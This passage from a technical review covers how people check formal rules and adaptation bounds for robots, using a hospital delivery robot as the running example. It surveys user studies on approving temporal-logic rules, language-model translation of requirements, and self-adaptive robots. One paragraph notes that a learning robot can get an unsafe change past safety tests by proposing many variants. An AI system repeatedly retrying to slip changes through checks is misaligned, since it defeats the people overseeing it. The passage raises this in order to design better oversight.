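STL also provides a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks a rule. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) gives the calculation. Each condition has a margin at each moment, such as $d - 0.8$. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts.

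| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score of this part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person, $d$ | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | |
| Margin, $d-0.8$ | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | Smallest: 0.1 |
| Distance to lift door, $g$ | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |
| Margin, $0.5-g$ | −3.5 | −2.6 | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Largest: 0.3 |

The whole run scores 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.3, so the robot kept to the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. If the person at second 3 had stood 20 centimetres closer, the score would have been −0.1, and a negative score means the robot broke the rule.

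The score depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that passes close to one person can get the same score as a robot that stays that close to people all the way. It can also miss a violation between two readings, since a person walking at 1.2 metres a second can step inside the limit and out again in less than a second. If a rule combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, taking the smaller of the two margins means little, so a display should show the score of each part separately.

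### Approving a rule

A person who approves a rule has to consider every run it permits. The lift rule has no speed limit, so a robot that passes a patient at full speed, 0.8 metres away, satisfies it. The rule can also be impossible to satisfy, as when a visitor is standing half a metre from the robot at the start.

Many researchers present temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that did so, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public, with some from research groups that work with formal logic. Participants saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. Beside the map, they saw a rule in signal temporal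 logic (STL) that restricted the blue team's movements.

Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Only the first answer meant that the rule was valid. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned 67 cents per correct answer. The rules appeared as formulas, as indented English text with the symbols spelled out, and as decision trees.

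Participants averaged 45% correct, compared with 33% for random guessing. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, but all the rules were short compared with those a real mobile robot would need.

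Participants more often than not judged valid rules correctly, but they also approved rules that allowed a loss more often than they rejected them. For oversight this is the worse kind of error, because wrongly rejecting a rule wastes time, while wrongly approving one lets unwanted behaviour through. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of checking whether any permitted plan would lose. People also generally find negative information harder to process than positive information. The bias resembles over-reliance on a moving robot, but it arises when people check the rules, before the robot moves.

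Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity was weakly associated with higher scores, but some of these participants scored poorly.

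### Making people work through examples

If people approve a rule after imagining one good run, making them construct several might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A single blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

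A control group only looked at the map and the rule. The other participants had to justify each answer by drawing runs on the map. They had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the rule to call it valid, or one losing run that satisfied the rule to call it invalid. Some of them got immediate feedback when a run broke the rule, and had to draw another.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
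|---|---|---|
| Looked at map and rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy across all groups was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. Participants who drew runs spent about twice as long for little or no benefit. Each group had only about 14 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up. Given the spread of the scores, the effect of drawing runs with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. The training also lasted only one session, and people may need longer to learn the skill.

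The runs that participants drew may explain why the exercise helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy. Participants who wrongly approved an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than those who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but took a few wins as proof that it never allowed a loss. Some of those who rejected it were presumably right for the wrong reason, because they had drawn a losing run that the rule actually forbade.

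One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If even that robot could not lose, the rule was valid. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose job is to find loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better at this task than experts in logic.

The two studies' scores of 45% and 65% can't be compared directly, because the first came from questions with three possible answers, where guessing alone gives 33%, and the second from questions with two, where it gives 50%. A common correction for guessing changes the scores to 18% and 30%, but it assumes that people who don't know the answer pick one at random, and the capture-the-flag players leaned towards approval. The studies also differed in the game, the rules, the introduction and the treatment of people who gave up.

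The bias towards approval appeared only in the first study. In the second, participants did about equally well on valid and invalid rules, perhaps because the question was simpler or because there was less data (roughly 430 answers against 1,860). Siu and colleagues found some further support for the bias when they reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether single runs satisfied an LTL formula. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in all but one comparison, which involved runs that broke the formula. The bias is therefore likely but not settled. In both studies, however, people's accuracy was too low for a safety check.

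### Misreadings of the operators

Some errors come from the operators themselves. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. Over two years, they tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. Later rounds measured how often people made mistakes when translating in each direction.

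| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an LTL formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write an LTL formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Writing a rule was much harder than reading one, and even experienced researchers got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong. Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors into recurring misconceptions. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In LTL, a condition without an operator applies only to the first moment, so a robot with the rule "drawer locked" may open the drawer one step later. This error was also the most common in Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, which describes a website where people practise LTL. Of 2,261 answers on the site, 23% were wrong,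 and 29% of the wrong ones involved a missing "always".

Many people mistakenly think that the "until" formula $x\,U\,y$ allows $y$ never to happen. Under this reading, a robot that must wait until a nurse confirms could wait forever and still satisfy the rule. In LTL, the robot breaks the rule if no nurse ever confirms, so a planner may report that it cannot guarantee success, because it does not control the nurses. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 made this mistake when reading formulas.

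Other people assume that $x$ must stop as soon as $y$ starts. The English word "until" can imply this, but it doesn't always. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two sentences. When told that a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination, most listeners expect the motor to switch off there. When told that the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, they don't expect it to leave the moment charging finishes. The LTL "until" operator never requires $x$ to stop, so a literal translation of the motor sentence would let the motor keep running after the robot arrives.

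These misconceptions can't explain all the errors in the capture-the-flag study, where the English text worked no better than the formula. A person may understand every word of a rule and still overlook a run it permits.

### Tools that produce examples

Instead of relying on people to imagine runs, software can generate them. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, describe STL Debugger, a program that runs in a web browser. The user enters a rule and can do three things with it:

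1. Test it on a recorded signal, such as the distance between two cars over time. The program computes whether the signal satisfies the rule, and by what margin. If the result surprises the user, the rule probably differs from what they meant.
2. Generate a signal that satisfies the rule. If the user would call that signal unacceptable, the rule is too loose. Entering the rule's negation instead produces a signal that the rule forbids, which can reveal that it is too strict.
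3. Compare two versions of a rule by generating a signal that satisfies one version and breaks the other. If a manager relaxed the distance limit from 0.8 to 0.6 metres, the program might show a robot passing someone at 0.7 metres.

Reimann and colleagues used the program while writing STL formulas for dangerous situations on motorways. Their early formula for danger was too loose, and the program soon produced an example with two cars too far apart to affect each other. They replaced the definition with one based on the safe distance between moving vehicles. This case convincingly shows that an example can expose a bad rule, but the users were experts who had helped build the tool. A single generated example also offers little protection. If only a few of the runs a rule permits are unacceptable, the program may well produce a harmless one, and the user may take it as confirmation, as participants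 did with the runs they drew themselves.

A program called PICK makes examples more informative by choosing only those on which candidate rules disagree. Prasad and colleagues present it in *Eventually, Understanding* for rules that a language model has proposed. In their example, a red light must be on in exactly one step, not necessarily the first. The same requirement for the hospital robot would be that it opens its drawer exactly once per trip. Suppose the language model offers two formulas, where $r$ means that the drawer is open and $X$ means "in the next step":

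| Run | $r \wedge F(G\,\neg r)$ | $\neg r\ U\ (r \wedge X(G\,\neg r))$ | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut, open, shut from then on | Forbidden | Permitted | Yes |
| Open, open, shut from then on | Permitted | Forbidden | No |

The first formula requires the drawer to be open at the start and permanently shut from some later point on. The second requires it to stay shut until it opens, and to be shut again from the next step on. A user who has never seen a formula can answer the question in the last column, and either answer is evidence for the second formula. PICK also adds versions of the candidates altered to reflect the known misconceptions. It eliminates candidates until one is left, or reports a problem if none remain.

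Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with people who knew essentially no LTL. The median participant classified 8 runs to choose among three candidates, 10 for seven candidates and 13 for nine. That is a reasonable amount of work for a rule that will stay in force for months, but these figures don't measure how often people ended up with the right rule. PICK asks people whether a single run is wanted, which is much easier than judging all the runs a rule permits, the task people failed at in the capture-the-flag study. However, every candidate may share the same gap. If none of them covers speed, no two will differ on whether a fast run is allowed, and the user will never see one.

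### Scoring many runs and watching a few

SPECOLA, the program by Mensah and Kress-Gazit, starts from runs that a robot has produced in a simulator. It lists the quantities the simulator can measure, helps the user write STL rules about them and computes each rule's robustness score as the robot moves. The user can then sort hundreds of runs by score and watch only the most interesting. Because this selection depends on the user's rules, it works even if the robot has misjudged a situation, unlike policy summaries based on the robot's own estimates.

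Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied SPECOLA to robot arms that follow written instructions, running each policy 50 times per task. In each case below, they found a fault in a rule by watching runs.

| Task | Rule | What the scores led them to |
|---|---|---|
| Put each of two mugs on its plate | Each mug's centre must be within 30 mm of the plate's centre | One policy failed 5 runs of 50, all by less than 4 mm. In all five, both mugs stood on their plates. |
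| The same task, other policy | The mugs must be in place at some moment | The policy succeeded 47 times, but the mugs stayed in place for a full second in only 16 runs. In one run, the gripper was still holding the mug and lifted it again. |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | Contact force must stay below 140 newtons | Two policies succeeded in 99 runs of 100, but broke the force limit in 89 of those, always while pressing the stove's button. |

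The first rule was too strict for the instruction, and the second was too loose because it required its condition to hold "eventually" when the task called for "always during the last second". The force limit did not distinguish a brief press from a long one. Mensah and Kress-Gazit replaced it with a rule that allowed up to 280 newtons, provided the force had been below 140 at some moment in the last half second. Only 27 of the 99 successful runs broke the new rule. Because this rule treats contact with a person the same as contact with a button, someone would have to judge whether 280 newtons is acceptable against a person before accepting the change on a real robot.

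A hospital could use the scores in the same way. A manager might watch two deliveries side by side, one in which the robot came within 0.79 metres of a visitor and one in which it stayed 0.81 metres away. If both look equally alarming, the limit is too low. Hurley and colleagues similarly propose validating a rule by showing people a varied set of runs that only just satisfy it, since these may be the edge cases that people fail to think of.

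But a low score shows only how close a run came to breaking the rule as written. The lift rule doesn't cover speed, so a run in which the robot races past a patient two metres away scores well, and a program looking for narrow margins will miss it. To find what a rule leaves out, the search has to use a behaviour measure that the rule doesn't mention. A sampling method like RoCUS could, for instance, look for the fastest or jerkiest runs among those that satisfy the rule.

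Mensah and Kress-Gazit interpreted the runs themselves and did not test SPECOLA with other users. The program also reads exact positions and forces from the simulator. On a real robot, $d$ would be the distance to the nearest person the robot has detected, so someone it failed to detect would not affect the score.

### From plain language to a formal rule

Nurses and transport managers won't write formulas, so a program has to translate their rules into formulas for them. Earlier translation programs accepted only structured or restricted English. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common approach, and they outperform older neural translators on shared tests.

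Language models that translate instructions into logical formulas still make mistakes that are easy to overlook. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) gives the example of a robot told to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there. The language model's formula required the robot to take the picture at the monument eventually, and to be at the monument always. The second requirement should have applied only after the robot arrived. As written, it applies from the first moment, so the robot cannot satisfy the formula unless it starts at the monument. The correct formula differs only in the position of one bracket.

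One way to catch such errors is to translate the formula back. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, built a system that works in a loop:

1. The user writes a requirement in plain English, and a language model turns it into an STL formula.
2. A separate program restates the formula in English. It sees only the formula and not the user's request, so it can't smooth over a mistake by guessing what the user wanted.
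3. The user accepts the restatement or writes a correction, and the language model tries again, for up to ten rounds.

For example, a user asked for a blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The restatement was that the blind would be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", because the translator had written "eventually" instead of "always". The user's correction fixed it. This loop of restatement and correction can fail if the language model is too weak. Another requirement was that a robot wait in a room, pick up food in a certain period, deliver it within two minutes and keep below a speed limit. After ten rounds, a small model's formula still covered only the waiting.

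Ye and Yin tested the loop on 500 requirements written by experts, a third of which were chosen to need a correction or clarification. The best models translated 89% correctly on the first attempt. With the loop, an automatic judge eventually accepted 99% of their formulas. Experts then checked 634 accepted formulas from all the models and found 629 correct.

In a test with real users, seven language models each translated 40 requirements, for a total of 280 sessions. Users accepted a rule in 202 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. But experts checked the rules that the automatic judge had accepted, not the ones that users had accepted, so the test doesn't show how often users approved a wrong rule.

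In another experiment, Ye and Yin made the automatic judge accept wrong formulas 10% of the time. With a mid-sized model, the share of requirements that ended in acceptance rose to 92%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76% to 62.5%. With the strongest model, the share of correct formulas fell by only about two percentage points, because that model produced few wrong formulas. A system's reported acceptance rate will therefore rise as its users become less careful, even though fewer of its formulas are correct.

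Other systems reduce the number of translations a person has to check. *ConformalNL2LTL* asks the user for help only when it is unsure. The user sets a target rate of correct translations. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the system reached 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%, and it asked for help in at most 4% of tasks. These results are for instructions similar to those used to calibrate the system, and hospital staff may phrase their requests differently. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) scores how well the restatement matches the request and withholds the formula if the score is too low.

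Designers have also worked on how to present the restatement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) links each phrase of the request to a part of the formula and discusses drawing rules as timelines. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a dialogue in which the robot's user confirms the order of the steps and which objects the words refer to. The second check is valuable because even a correct formula about "the bed" fails if the robot has picked the wrong bed.

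All of these methods help users check whether the formula matches what they wrote, but that is not enough to validate the rule. If a manager asks the robot to keep 0.8 metres from everyone, the manager will accept an accurate restatement of that rule without learning from it that the robot may block the lift lobby throughout visiting hours. Ye and Yin go too far when they conclude that such feedback ensures that the rule is the one its author intended. Their users can correct a missing threshold once they see it, but the capture-the-flag participants also had rules in plain English and still approved many that allowed a loss.

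### What a display should ask for

A person's approval of a rule adds less assurance than it appears to. Suppose a translator gets 89% of rules right, and a manager rejects half of the wrong rules and a tenth of the right ones. About 6% of the approved rules will still be wrong, compared with 11% if the manager approves everything. The record of approvals would look much the same either way, and the manager's confidence would not help distinguish the two cases. A hospital that rechecks only the rules the manager feels unsure about would probably miss many of the bad ones.

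A better display would use judgements that people can make more reliably. The manager could mark a run as acceptable or not before the display shows whether it satisfies the rule. The manager would then have no proposed answer to agree with, and any mismatch between the mark and the rule's result would point to a specific fault. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several rules is valid, instead of whether one particular rule is, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer.

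The display should search for bad runs automatically, since people tend to look for good ones. For each new rule, it could show the worst permitted runs that a program can find, judged by measures such as speed, waiting time and closeness to people, whether or not the rule mentions those measures. It should also show how much normal service the rule would prevent. This help is most needed for long lists of rules, because a manager who approves twenty at once also has to foresee how they combine. The experiments used single short rules.

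A hospital can measure how well people check rules by mixing a few deliberately faulty ones into those awaiting approval, while making sure the faulty rules never reach a robot. The sensitivity $d'$ from the headset collision experiment would be a suitable score. The same test could show whether staff who know the ward do better than the volunteers in the game studies. Staff know what can go wrong in a corridor at shift change, but their aims are less clear-cut than winning a game, and they have other work to do.

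## Bounds on a robot that changes its own behaviour

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging whether robots deserve trust, the checks a robot has passed may no longer support trusting it once its tasks, surroundings, hardware, software or users change. A robot that adapts causes such a change itself. An adaptation bound can limit that change, but a person must first choose which quantity to bound.

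### What to put the bound on

| Bound on | Example for the hospital robot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Top speed never above 1.5 metres a second | How the robot behaves at that speed on another floor |
| Behaviour measures | Always able to stop within 1 metre | Which settings the robot uses to manage this |
| Rate of change | At most a tenth faster each week | Where the speed ends up after many weeks |
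| Range of conditions | Learning only at night, in empty corridors | What the robot learns there |
| Degree of independence | No change to its distance from people without approval | Whether the person approves the right changes |

Stopping distance illustrates the difference between settings and behaviour. Ignoring reaction time, it is $v^2/2a$ for speed $v$ and braking rate $a$, as in the earlier corridor calculation. Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared on a dry floor and at half that rate on a wet one.

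| Bound | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 1.5 m/s | Needs up to 1.1 m to stop | Needs up to 2.25 m to stop |
| Must stop within 1 m | May drive at about 1.4 m/s | May drive at 1.0 m/s |

If the robot keeps driving at its speed cap when the floor gets wet, the distance it needs to stop doubles. The stopping rule keeps that distance fixed, so the robot has to slow down. A manager who is worried about the robot hitting people as they step out of doorways will want the stopping rule, even though the speed cap is easier to enter.

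One advantage of the speed cap is that anyone can check it by reading a number. To obey the stopping rule, the robot has to estimate correctly how well it can brake. If it classifies a wet floor as dry, it drives at 1.4 metres a second and needs 2 metres to stop. A cap of 1.0 metres a second would keep it within the limit on both floors without any information about the floor, but would add about 18 seconds over 60 metres of dry corridor. It may be best to use both kinds of bound, with the stopping rule for normal operation and a cap in case the robot misclassifies the floor.

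*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda, notes that a robot's physical form may also vary during operation, so its software has to track those changes. A delivery robot that starts towing a heavy trolley may need more room to stop, even though its settings haven't changed.

Industrial robots already use bounds on behaviour. *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, a press release from the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF, describes an arm that moves fast while its work zone is empty. When a person approaches, it slows to the highest speed acceptable for the body part it might touch. The same bound could apply while the robot learns new movements.

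A bound on the rate of change needs a fixed reference point. If the hospital lets its robot get a tenth faster each week, starting from 0.9 metres a second, the robot reaches 1.9 metres a second after eight weeks and takes 4.6 times as far to stop, even though each increase was within the bound. The hospital should therefore measure the increase from the last speed a person approved, not from last week's speed.

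A bound on the conditions in which a robot may learn works only if the robot can detect when it is outside them. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) presents a program that flags unfamiliar conditions, and demonstrates it on a robot in an office. The program relies on a digital twin, a simulation that is kept synchronized with the real robot. If a robot may learn only in empty corridors and such a program misses a visitor, the robot will go on learning with the visitor there.

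### Checking a change before it takes effect

Engineers often build self-adapting software as a loop that monitors a system, analyses what has changed, plans a response and executes it. *ROSA* (2025) describes a version for robots in which all four steps read from and write to one central store of knowledge. This basic loop does not require a check on the plan before the robot carries it out.

Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, add such a check. They lead RoboSAPIENS, a European project that aims to let robots adapt to situations nobody planned for while staying at least as safe as before. One of their examples is a small wheeled robot that estimates its remaining battery life on the assumption that the floor is uniform. On an uneven floor, the extended loop might run as follows:

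1. Monitor: the battery drains faster than predicted in one corridor.
2. Analyse: the software attributes this to a rough floor instead of an ageing battery, and concludes that the robot should adapt.
3. Plan: it proposes a penalty for routes that cross the rough floor.
4. Legitimate: it checks whether the robot would still do its job safely and well enough with this penalty. It tries the change on a digital twin and, if necessary, in experiments on the robot itself.
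5. Execute: the navigation program starts using the penalty.

The check is only as good as its assumptions, so Larsen and colleagues add a separate trustworthiness checker alongside the robot's control software to test those assumptions while the robot is running. Experiments must also pass this checker. For example, the loop may steer a ship in zigzags to learn how it responds after a change to its hull. This is safe only with enough clear water around the ship.

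Larsen and colleagues put "guarantee" in quotation marks, and they explain in a footnote that their method cannot correct a wrong picture of the situation caused by wrong sensor data. The project's design also lets the loop alter the sensor data that the navigation program receives, to improve the map. The checker should measure distances from the original readings, because an error in the altered map could hide a violation.

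Adaptations that add new functions or hardware are especially hard to check, because the number of possible configurations can grow exponentially. Ten new functions that the robot can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations. Checking also depends on the quality of the tests, which *UAMTERS* (2026) measures by planting faults in the robot's software and counting how many the tests detect.

A learning robot is more likely than a human programmer to get an unsafe change past such tests, because it can keep trying. If the planner proposes ten variants of an unsafe change, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. A screen that shows only the accepted change, with a green tick, hides the earlier rejections. It should list the rejected proposals too, and the loop should stop and call a person after a few of them.

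RoboSAPIENS is still a research effort. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025), a paper from the project, describes the partners as still putting the loop into their robots' software. The official progress report up to June 2025, CORDIS's *Robotic Safe Adaptation In unprecedented Situations*, gives the target as technology readiness level 4, a laboratory demonstration. According to the same report, engineers write the safety properties and assumptions in special notations. A hospital manager would find these about as hard to check as temporal logic, and would depend on an engineer to set the bound.

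### Self-certification

Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose a robot that checks whether it is still inside the boundary within which a regulator certified it, and takes precautions if it is about to leave. They call this self-certification, although the robot cannot approve its own changes or certify itself for anything new.

To do this, the robot needs a safety model and a self model. The safety model defines the boundary, which is taken from the documents supporting the original certificate. The self model describes what each part of the robot should be able to do, and the software updates it as parts wear out or fail. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, the software can detect that something is wrong with it.

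In Fisher and colleagues' main example, a drone must send its flight status to its user at least once a second. In the notation of the previous section, the rule is

$$G\,F_{[0,1]}(\text{status sent})$$

According to the self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the software infers that the drone can't send and has therefore broken the rule, so it raises an alarm. The alarm is precautionary, since the damage may have affected only reception. The drone then checks whether it can still send. If it can, it may continue. Otherwise it looks for another way to meet the rule, and in the worst case makes an emergency landing.

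The same method would suit the hospital robot. If its certificate assumes braking of at least 1 metre per second squared, the robot can measure its braking at every stop. A reading of 0.5 is outside the boundary, so the robot slows down and notifies the fleet supervisor. The display could be a plain list of each assumption, its permitted range and its current value. Most people could read it without training and see which assumption had failed.

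A list like this covers only the assumptions someone has written down. Fisher and colleagues criticise existing certification for assuming that engineers can identify a fixed set of hazards in advance. But their own monitors come from the same documents, and they expect to write the first monitors by hand. They also acknowledge that a sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to catch than one that slows down. Their paper presents a design and a worked example, but no trial on a robot.

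### Comparing the old skill with the new one

*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) shows users a robot's behaviour before and after a change, whereas neither of the two projects above centres on what the user sees. Its robot arm fits bearing rings and finishes surfaces. People can modify the arm's movements by pushing it, by speaking or typing, or by dragging points on a web page. The page then draws the original path in blue and the new one in yellow. Users can inspect both paths before the arm moves, and can delete any added point.

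A person initiates the changes to the robot's behaviour, so most of them are customisation rather than adaptation. However, the language model that interprets spoken and typed requests can change something the user didn't ask it to change. The model can only choose from a fixed set of functions, and the software rejects values outside a permitted range. For example, the arm must press with a force between 5 and 30 newtons while finishing a surface.

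These bounds apply to settings and have the usual weaknesses of such bounds. Knauer and colleagues started from the values in their demonstrations, such as a force of 15 newtons, and added a margin around the range that had produced sensible behaviour during development. They say that the bounds fit only this workstation and its tools, and that another setup needs new ones. The bounds also don't vary with the task, so the arm may press on a delicate part as hard as on a sturdy one. The published list gives no permitted range of positions for points that the language model adds to the path.

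In separate tests, the software interpreted commands as intended in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of change. The most common error was an unrequested change of speed alongside a correct change of path. The bounds would not catch this if the new speed was within the allowed range. The blue and yellow lines wouldn't reveal it either, because they show the arm's path but not its speed. One of the paper's illustrations shows the change in speed with a transparent arm moving at the old speed next to a solid arm moving at the new one. Any display that compares two policies should show at least the path, speed and closest distance.

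A safeguard may also be off while the robot's behaviour is being changed. The system disables its collision stop so that people can push the arm. A hospital that limits what its robot may learn should also limit what the robot may do while learning.

When visitors to a 2025 trade fair tried the system, Knauer and colleagues noticed that the visitors often looked at the path before and after a change. The researchers did not measure whether anyone spotted a bad change, and their planned formal user study won't either, because it is about which way of changing the robot people prefer.

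### Priorities that change while the robot works

Some robots change the weights on their goals instead of changing their movements. *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* (Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser, 2022) describes a planner that does this when its task, surroundings or users' wishes change. Engineers write the rules for these changes, such as raising the weight on privacy when a person enters the area.

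In one example, a warehouse robot can take three routes. Safety, time and privacy start with equal weights. When the robot has to carry a dangerous item, the weights change to 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for time and 0 for privacy. A person may also enter and close off location 5.

| What has changed | Route chosen | Collision cost | Travel time | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Via 4 and 5 | 3 | 3.24 | 0 |
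| Location 5 closed | Via 4 and 3 | 2 | 3.65 | 1 |
| Dangerous item | Via 2 and 3 | 1 | 3.41 | 3 |
| Both | Via 2 and 3 | 1 | 3.41 | 3 |

The planner reacts sensibly to each change, but the dangerous item sends the robot through the most private part of the building. A manager might try to prevent this by requiring a privacy weight of at least 0.1, but the robot would still take the private route if the other two weights stayed in the same proportion. The privacy weight would have to reach about 0.32 before the route changed, and this figure would be different in another building. A limit of 2 on the privacy cost rules out the route directly, so bounding the behaviour is safer than bounding the setting, as with speed and stopping distance.

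The planner's own score would also make a poor display. When location 5 closes, the score of the route via 2 and 3 falls from 0.607 to 0.457, so someone watching a graph of it would think the robot had got worse, although the route is the same. The score falls because it depends on the worst available route, as in the two-route example, and the closure removes the worst route for collisions.

When two limits conflict, the planner can sometimes resolve the conflict without a person. One of its example rules replaces two conflicting soft limits with their average. Suppose a nurse wants the robot to stay at least 0.8 metres from the beds, and a porter wants it at most 0.6 metres away to keep the corridor free. The average, 0.7 metres, satisfies neither of them. According to the 2022 paper, averaging may be valid only for soft limits. When hard or safety-related limits conflict, the planner refers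 the conflict to a person, because safety standards require people to assess changes that affect safety.

The 2022 paper left the user interface and a study with people to later work. *What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, by Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, then presented OBJUST, the published version of the tool from Nilsson's thesis. Users set the weights by using sliders to compare the goals in pairs, but they can't state how far the robot may shift the weights by itself.

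Adding this would be fairly easy. Each slider could have a shaded band showing how far the robot may move the weight. The weight-sampling method for trade-off displays could then list every route the robot might switch to within these bands, and the manager could reject a band if it allows an unacceptable route.

### Limits that depend on the situation

One speed limit for all situations is usually too strict in some and too loose in others. *Behavior adaptation for mobile robots via semantic map compositions of constraint-based controllers* (Chen, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for application developers to attach limits to kinds of places, much as road signs do. The developer marks areas on a map with one of four rules: stop, drive forward at a certain speed, avoid, or do not enter. An area can be defined by a kind of object, such as the 5 centimetres around every chair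 in the kitchen, and the software works out where that is. Each rule also has a reason, such as preventing damage or making progress, and a ranking of the reasons settles conflicts between rules.

Developers can use only behaviours that control engineers have already built. A new behaviour, such as keeping enough space from walls, needs new control software. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from introducing an untested kind of movement by editing the map.

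Writing a rule for every combination of conditions takes a lot of work, so a program could learn the limits from a person's choices. Haije (2019) tested this with a simulated reconnaissance drone in *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents*, a master's thesis at Radboud University and the Dutch research organisation TNO. Seven yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, night or an enemy tank nearby, made 128 scenarios. For each scenario, three participants set seven limits, including the drone's speed, its distance from the tank and whether it could fly over a village.

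A program learned from three quarters of each person's answers and predicted the rest. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.95, but only 0.60 without information about the conditions. Most of the models improved little after about 50 examples, so a hospital manager might need to judge only a few dozen situations. However, three people are far too few to generalise from, and every test scenario combined the same seven conditions, so the program was never tested on a new one.

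The participants also disagreed. One wanted extra caution in fog, while another reasoned that the drone could pass close by because a tank crew can't see through fog. When Haije trained the program on several people's combined answers, average scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.80. A robot that learned its limits from everyone on a ward could end up with limits that none of them would have chosen.

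Participants rated their control over the drone at 9 out of 10, although they never saw it fly. Haije acknowledges that they may have imagined a drone that did exactly what they meant. A high score for the program therefore shows that it can predict the limits a person will set, but not whether those limits produce the behaviour the person wants. The program also sometimes relied on conditions other than those the participant had described. One participant named the arrival of an important visitor as a reason to fly faster, but the model of that person's speed limits did not use this condition and still scored 0.97. A display should show each learned limit in words, with the conditions it depends on, so that the user can correct it.

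A limit that the robot learns can change, so it cannot serve as the outer bound. If a manager often allows higher speeds on quiet nights, the program will predict higher limits for nights in general. The hospital still needs a bound that the program cannot change, and the learned limits should only restrict the robot further.

### Showing behaviour that the robot has not learned yet

A person who sets a bound has to judge behaviour that doesn't exist yet. None of the works discussed here tests a display made for choosing adaptation bounds, so it is unknown how well people can do this. What such a display could show depends on the kind of bound.

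A display can show the worst case that a bound on behaviour permits. If the robot must always be able to stop within a metre, a headset can draw a one-metre zone in front of the robot. The zone stays correct whatever the robot learns, provided that a separate check enforces the rule. For a manager, the best reason to prefer bounds on behaviour may be that a display can show them directly.

A bound on settings needs more computation. The program can run the robot with every combination of the settings' lowest and highest permitted values and show the worst runs. Five settings give 32 combinations. Testing them all in the 729 corridor situations from the first section takes 23,328 runs, or about 47 minutes at the speed of the bottle experiment. The worst combination could still lie between the extremes. The method doesn't work for a neural network that retrains itself, because the network has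 far too many internal numbers to try every combination.

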